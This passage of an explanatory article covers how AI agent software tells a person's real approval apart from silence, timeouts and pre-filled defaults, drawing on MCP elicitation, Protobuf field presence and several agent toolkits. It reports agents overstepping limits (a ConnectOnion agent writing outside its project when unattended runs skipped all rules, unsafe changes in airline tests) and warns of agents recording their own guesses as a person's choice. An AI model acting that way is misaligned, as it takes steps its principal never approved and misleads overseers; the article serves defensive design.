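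The simplest remedy is to add a third value, besides true and false, that means no one has answered. JSON, a text format that many agent tools use for messages, has null, which can stand for a field that exists but has no value. An agent that reads null can treat the question as unanswered, as long as no program along the way has replaced null with "false".

Protocol Buffers, Google's format for passing structured data between programs, handles this problem with field presence, which Protobuf's *Application Note* divides into two kinds. With implicit presence, a program stores only a field's value and doesn't send the field if that value equals the default, such as zero or empty text. The default can then mean that someone chose that value, that someone cleared the field, or that nobody ever set it. With explicit presence, the program also stores whether the field has been set, and other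 programs can check this separately from the value.

The difference matters most when people change their minds. Suppose the manager once allowed the agent to delete old folders and now switches that permission off. Her settings page sends only her changes to a server, which merges them into the stored settings. Under implicit presence, the merge skips any field that holds its default value. "False" is the default, so the server keeps the old "true" and the agent keeps a permission that she has withdrawn. Explicit presence would let the "false" through. (Programmers can also send a separate list of the fields to update.)

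A deliberate choice can also be lost in transit. In an example from Protobuf, one program tracks presence (whether a field has been set) and another doesn't. The first sets a number to zero and sends it to the second, which sends it back, and the first then reads the number as unset. A manager's "no" could become "no answer" in the same way. Lists are worse because Protobuf never tracks their presence. If "folders to keep" is empty, the manager may have decided to keep none or may never have seen the question.

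Tracking whether every field has been set would be tedious. AIP's *Unset field values*, a guideline for designing programming interfaces, recommends it only where an unset field means something different from the default. In its example, a book rated zero differs from a book nobody has rated. Permission to delete files clearly needs this tracking, but the order in which an agent sorts invoices probably does not.

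Explicit presence shows only that something set the field. If a box on a set-up form is ticked by default and the form then submits its contents, the field counts as set even if the manager never chose that value.

### Accept, decline and cancel

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard. A server provides the tools, and a client in the program the manager uses connects the agent to them. When a tool needs something from her partway through a job, the server can ask the client to show her a form. *Elicitation* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) defines three responses the client can send back. "Accept" means she explicitly approved and submitted the form, "decline" means she explicitly refused, and "cancel" means she dismissed it without making a choice. The June 2025 version already had the same three responses (Model Context Protocol, 2025).

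A server that receives "cancel" therefore has no reason to conclude that the manager left the decision to the agent. Cursor's false skips, by contrast, suggested that she had. "Cancel" is still rather broad, since it covers both a user who pressed Escape and a browser that failed to load the form, so the manager may not have seen the question. The standard suggests asking again later, which suits both cases. It has no separate response for a question that timed out, though servers must handle a client that fails to process the request.

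The latest version, from July 2026, changes how servers get answers from users. Servers used to send the question over a connection that had to stay open. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) announcement, the server now replies that it needs input, and the client repeats the original request with the answers attached, so a question can survive a dropped connection. Supabase, a database company, plans to use the new method to ask users for confirmation before running a query that would delete data. The Model Context Protocol (2026) list of changes says that a client whose connection breaks during a request must send it again as a new request. This makes a lost answer easier to notice, but it doesn't show who supplied the answers that arrive.

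### How a default comes back as an answer

At first, only true-or-false fields in these forms could have a default. The November version (Model Context Protocol, 2025) extended defaults to text, numbers and lists of options. The Model Context Protocol proposal behind the change argued that people had to type obvious information, for example when replying to an email. It also argued that the change raised no new security concerns, because users can see the defaults and change them before submitting.

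That is convincing for the subject line of an email, but less so for a form that asks what to do with "Old projects" and has "delete" already selected. Planet49's ticked box was visible too. If the manager presses "Submit" without reading, the server receives "accept" and "delete", just as it would if she had considered every option and picked those. The response doesn't record which fields she touched.

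Software can also add the default after the manager has finished. The protocol's official toolkit for TypeScript, a programming language, has an option called applyDefaults. According to Model Context Protocol's *Capabilities*, from the documentation for the toolkit's first version, this option fills in defaults for fields the user didn't provide and isn't part of the protocol. If the manager left a question blank because she wanted to think about it, the server would still receive an answer.

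Some sample code answers forms without asking the user. The example in *Elicitation*, from the client-building library mcp-use, accepts every form with its default values, although it waits for the user to finish when a request sends them to a web page. A developer who copied it unchanged would have a product that agrees to every form on the user's behalf. Model Context Protocol's *Handle requests from the server*, written for a test version of the official toolkit, describes the response as the user's decision, but its example code returns "accept" and the city of Lisbon, and the tool then ships a travel mug there. The code is a demonstration, and a comment tells developers to show the form, but a server can't distinguish its automatic response from a real customer's choice.

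ExMCP, a toolkit for the programming language Elixir, also has a setting that accepts forms with their defaults, but its documentation restricts the setting to automated testing. Otherwise, ExMCP declines the form if the developer hasn't supplied a way to ask the user. This is much safer but still slightly false, because "decline" is supposed to mean that a person refused. An agent might conclude that the manager wants to keep "Old projects" and never raise the matter again. In mcp-use, the tool call fails if the client has no code for handling forms, which is inconvenient but doesn't attribute a decision to anyone.

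Server developers can prevent much of this. If a field has consequences, they can make it required and give it no default. Software that fills in defaults then leaves the field empty, and the official toolkit's automatic check rejects the incomplete form. A list offering "delete", "archive" and "leave alone", with nothing selected, also works better than a tick box, because an empty tick box looks like an answer. These measures don't stop a client from making up a value, as the client in the Lisbon example does.

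### A record of who answered

An agent needs to know where a value came from to tell whether it was a choice or a default. A useful record would contain the value, its source, what the person was shown, the time, the action it covers and when it expires. The source would be a person, a standing setting a person made earlier, a software default, or an inference by the model.

The table shows this record for the shared drive in three cases. In two, the agent asks about "Old projects" at ten in the morning. In the other, the manager submitted the set-up form a month ago without touching the ticked box.

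| | She answers yes | The question times out | She left the box ticked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | Delete | None | Remove |
| Source | Person (the manager, signed in) | None (a timer closed the question) | Software default |
| What was shown | Folder name, 312 files, four possible contracts, no backup | The same message, delivered but unopened | "Remove files unopened for three years", already ticked |
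| Time | Asked 10:00, answered 10:04 | Asked 10:00, closed 11:00 | Form submitted a month ago |
| Action covered | Permanent deletion of this folder as listed | None | Removal of old files in general |
| Expiry | End of the day, or any change to the folder | Not applicable | The first time it would permit a permanent step |

If the record left out the source, the yes and the ticked box would look similar, and an agent might reasonably treat the box as the broader permission. The record also keeps the four possible contracts, so if the manager later says she didn't know about them, her colleagues can check whether the agent told her.

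The software that displays the question should record the source of the answer, because it can observe whether the person clicked. The model should not be able to enter "person" as the source, since an agent trying to finish a task could otherwise label its own guess as the person's choice. The software also has to know which person clicked. The Model Context Protocol requires servers to tie each request to a user's identity and forbids them to trust an identity that the client only asserts.

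A standing setting needs a link to the moment when somebody made it. Otherwise, a default that has sat in a settings file for a year will start to look like office policy. An inference, such as that the manager usually likes empty folders deleted, can be useful, but the agent must label it as an inference when storing it. The memory systems that Chen and colleagues tested lost this distinction when they stored unanswered proposals as confirmed.

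Every program that copies the value should also copy its source. Some will fail to, so programmers can borrow a convention from Protocol Buffers. In a field with a fixed set of options, the option numbered zero is usually called "unknown", and programs read that option if the field is missing. If the source field follows this convention and a program drops it, the next program will read "unknown" instead of "person". The manager may have to answer again, but nobody will mistake a default for her decision.

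People who disagree about whether silence counts as permission could all use the same record. Someone with the strict view would act only on a person's answer or a standing setting that a person made. Someone who accepts deemed consent would check whether the manager opened the notice and had agreed to the arrangement, and someone who weighs silence as evidence would also look at how quickly she usually replies.

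### What happens when time runs out

An expired timer shows only that time has passed. The developer still has to decide what the agent does next, and that decision should depend on the consequences of a mistake.

| When no answer comes, the agent | Best suited to | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Waits | Permanent steps that can be late | Deleting "Old projects" |
| Refuses the step and continues the job | Optional steps in a job with a deadline | Merging two clients' folders before Friday's audit |
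| Takes a reversible step | Cases where delay is costly and someone will notice a mistake while the agent can still undo it | Moving the folder to an archive with no expiry date |
| Proceeds | Trivial choices and emergencies | Sorting invoices by date, or finishing a half-moved database |

An agent can wait for an answer without keeping its program running. Anthropic's developer toolkit lets an application defer an approval request, shut down, and resume the saved session once the person replies. This removes one technical reason for a short timer, but circumstances can change during a long wait. If a colleague puts this year's invoices in "Old projects" before the manager says yes, the agent should show her the new contents and ask again.

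An agent that refuses the step and moves on should record that the software refused because nobody answered. It should also list the step in its final report, so the manager can still ask for it. A late answer from her counts as a new instruction, even if the timer ran out hours earlier.

Proceeding is the default with the fewest uses. If a step is harmless enough to take without an answer, the agent usually didn't need to ask. It could have sorted the invoices and mentioned it afterwards. The half-moved database is the exception, because stopping could do serious damage.

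### When nobody is there to ask

Unattended runs are harder, since the developer knows in advance that nobody will answer. ConnectOnion, a toolkit for building agents, handled them wrongly at first. Its *No Dialog Is Not Approval* describes a test in which the agent had no screen or other way to request approval. Someone asked it to write a file outside its project, and it did. When the same agent ran in a chat window, the software detected that the file was outside the project and refused.

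The cause was an old shortcut that skipped the safety rules in unattended runs. The rules sorted each action into "allow", "deny" or "ask", and "ask" opened a dialog box. Unattended runs had no dialog box to open, so the software skipped all the rules, including "deny", which gave the agent the most freedom when nobody was supervising it.

ConnectOnion considered refusing everything in unattended runs but decided that this would make them useless, since their purpose is to read and edit files inside the project. The repaired version applies the same rules everywhere and changes only "ask" to "deny" when nobody can answer. The agent can edit files inside the project but can't write elsewhere or use tools the rules don't cover. An operator who wants to give the agent more freedom has to select that explicitly.

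Claude Code's "don't ask" mode works similarly. According to Anthropic, the software checks rules that forbid an action before rules that allow it, and a forbidden action stays forbidden even in the mode that approves almost everything. If a rule requires a person's confirmation, "don't ask" mode refuses the action. It also refuses use of the tool for clarifying questions, so the model gets a clear signal that it can't ask, which is better than an invented answer. A few especially destructive deletions stay blocked even if a rule allows them, though Anthropic warns that the check can miss some commands.

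The wording of a refusal matters because the agent reads it and may change its approach. If the message is "The user refused", the agent may conclude that the manager dislikes the idea and might drop it for good, whereas "Nobody was available to approve this" lets it know to save the question for her return.

### When to make people choose

A developer can also avoid silence by making the manager choose before she continues. *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions* (Carroll et al., 2009) examines a company that required new employees to state whether they wanted to join its pension plan. Enrolment was initially 28 percentage points higher than under the opt-in system the company used later.

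Carroll and colleagues also worked out when each approach is best. Requiring a choice is better when people tend to put the decision off and their needs differ widely. A default is better when most people need the same thing, or when they don't understand the subject well enough to choose for themselves.

How long to keep old files is a good candidate for a required choice, because a law firm and a flower shop need different answers and neither is likely to choose one unprompted. The set-up form is a poor place to ask, since the manager hasn't yet seen which folders the rule would affect, but the agent could ask when it finds the first one. The naming style for archived folders can have a default. So can a technical setting that most managers would have no basis for choosing, such as whether to verify copies after moving a database.

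People can also answer a required question carelessly just to get past it, and others, like Virginia's undecided residents, don't have an answer yet. The agent's form should therefore include a "decide later" option, and the agent should leave the files alone if the manager picks it. The agent then has a record of her saying she hasn't decided.

### Tying a yes to one unchanged action

Even a genuine approval can mislead if the action changes afterwards. *Authorization Closure Graph* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents and tests software that keeps approvals up to date. The software stores the user's permissions, facts from reliable sources and the consequences that follow from them in a graph, a network of linked items, and gives each item a version number. When an item changes, the software cancels only the approvals that depend on it.

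Some consequences need the user's explicit confirmation. For such a consequence, *v*, the rule is:

authority(*v*) = available(*v*) × approved(*v*)

Each term is either 0 or 1. Available(*v*) is 1 if *v* uses the current version of everything it depends on, and approved(*v*) is 1 only if the user has explicitly approved the current version. Only an authenticated response from the user counts as approval, so a timeout leaves approved(*v*) at 0. If the manager approves deleting "Old projects" with 312 files and a colleague adds another, the version changes and her approval lapses, but her approval to archive a different folder still stands.

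For other permissions, the software checks a limit. If a user caps a fare at $100, the agent can pay $80 without asking again, but it can't pay $120 unless the user raises the cap. Approving an action doesn't automatically approve its side effects. If a traveller agrees to pay for a $348 flight with a $500 certificate that gives no change, the agent must separately get the traveller's agreement to lose the other $152.

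The software checks every version again just before acting. If the agent has changed any detail of the action, the software treats it as a new action. Each approval also has a limited number of uses, so the agent can't keep reusing it.

Wang and colleagues tested the design with three models on 164 simulated customer-service tasks for an airline and a shop. When the rules were only in their prompts, the models made at least one unsafe change in 75 of 492 runs. With the graph, they did so in 8. Task completion improved or stayed level in five of the six combinations of model and business. Without separate approval for side effects, unsafe airline runs rose from 6 to 18 across the three models.

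In another set of cases, permissions or facts changed just before the agent acted, and up to four missing items could be supplied. Software that reused old approvals without checking them acted unsafely in 702 cases. Cancelling every approval after any change prevented unsafe actions but completed only 37.5% of the cases, because it reached the limit of four items. The graph also prevented unsafe actions and completed 91.7% of the cases.

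These cases show how the mechanism works but don't measure how often approvals go stale in real offices, and the customers in the other tasks were simulated. The design also depends on developers correctly listing what each action affects. If nobody specifies that deleting a folder breaks the links in a colleague's spreadsheet, the software won't prompt the principal about it.

### An agent that learned to wait for consent

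The person whose consent matters isn't always the principal. *Searching for Privacy Risks in LLM Agents via Simulation* (Zhang and Yang, 2025) simulated an agent that held someone's private information while another agent tried to obtain it. A language model studied the leaks and rewrote the first agent's instructions to prevent more.

The instructions became steadily stricter about consent. An early improved version told the agent to get explicit consent from the person concerned and to refuse if it couldn't verify that consent. In a later two-stage version, an agent that received a legitimate request asked the person for consent and then waited. Only a reply from that person's own account could end the wait, however urgent the request. If the person never replied, the information stayed private, so silence had the same effect as a refusal.

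Zhang and Yang scored leaks from 0% (nothing got out) to 100% (everything got out in the agent's first action). Against the most determined requests, the stricter instructions reduced the average score from 42.2% to 7.1%. They were less effective for some other models, and two did no better than with the earlier version. Written instructions depend on the model following them. Wang and colleagues instead put the check in software outside the model.

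At first, the strict agent gave a helpful response only 31.2% of the time when the other agent just wanted to chat, compared with 93.4% under the original instructions. Adding one sentence that told it to deal promptly with messages unrelated to sensitive information raised this to 96.2% without weakening the protection. Similarly, an agent waiting for an answer about "Old projects" can keep sorting invoices.

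But the simulation couldn't test whether an agent withholds information it should share. Zhang and Yang switched off the simulated person whose consent was needed after the information had been handed over, so consent could never arrive and waiting was always correct. An agent that refused every request would have scored perfectly on privacy. A fuller test would have some people agree, some refuse and some never reply, and would count the information the agent wrongly withheld as well as what it leaked.

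### What the safeguards cost

Tying approvals to exact actions produces more questions, and people who face too many stop reading them. Scoped permissions can reduce the number. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra et al., 2026) describes a tool that replaces a general "always allow" with choices such as "this file only" or "anything in this folder". The tool saves the user's choice and prompts again only if the agent goes beyond it. In recorded tasks, it let 98.3% of harmless actions through without a prompt and caught 99.4% of actions that exceeded the user's permission.

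In 50 real sessions, the tool caught 278 of 291 such actions (95.5%). Li and colleagues also tried it with 16 people, who granted lasting permissions 3.5 times as often when they could limit them. Fifteen preferred the tool to the ordinary prompts. The trial is encouraging but too small to show whether people would still choose the narrow option after a month, or just pick the broadest one to stop the questions.

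More states also mean more code that can go wrong. If a server distinguishes a timeout from a refusal but the client has only "accept", "decline" and "cancel", a programmer has to choose the nearest match and loses the distinction. To limit the work, developers can keep full records only for steps with real consequences, much as the guideline on unset fields recommends. For everything else, the agent can use a default and label it as one.

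Few managers will read these records, because an agent that handles two hundred folders a week would produce thousands of entries a year. A long log may reassure an office even if nobody checks it. The entries are useful mainly to software, which can look up the source and expiry before each deletion and block the deletion if no person approved it. People need them when something is missing, or when a default is about to permit a permanent step for the first time.

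The records also show when the manager opened a message, how long she took to answer and which questions she ignored, and her employer might use them to judge her work. Once a question is settled, an office can reduce that risk by keeping only her answer, the action it covered and what she was shown.
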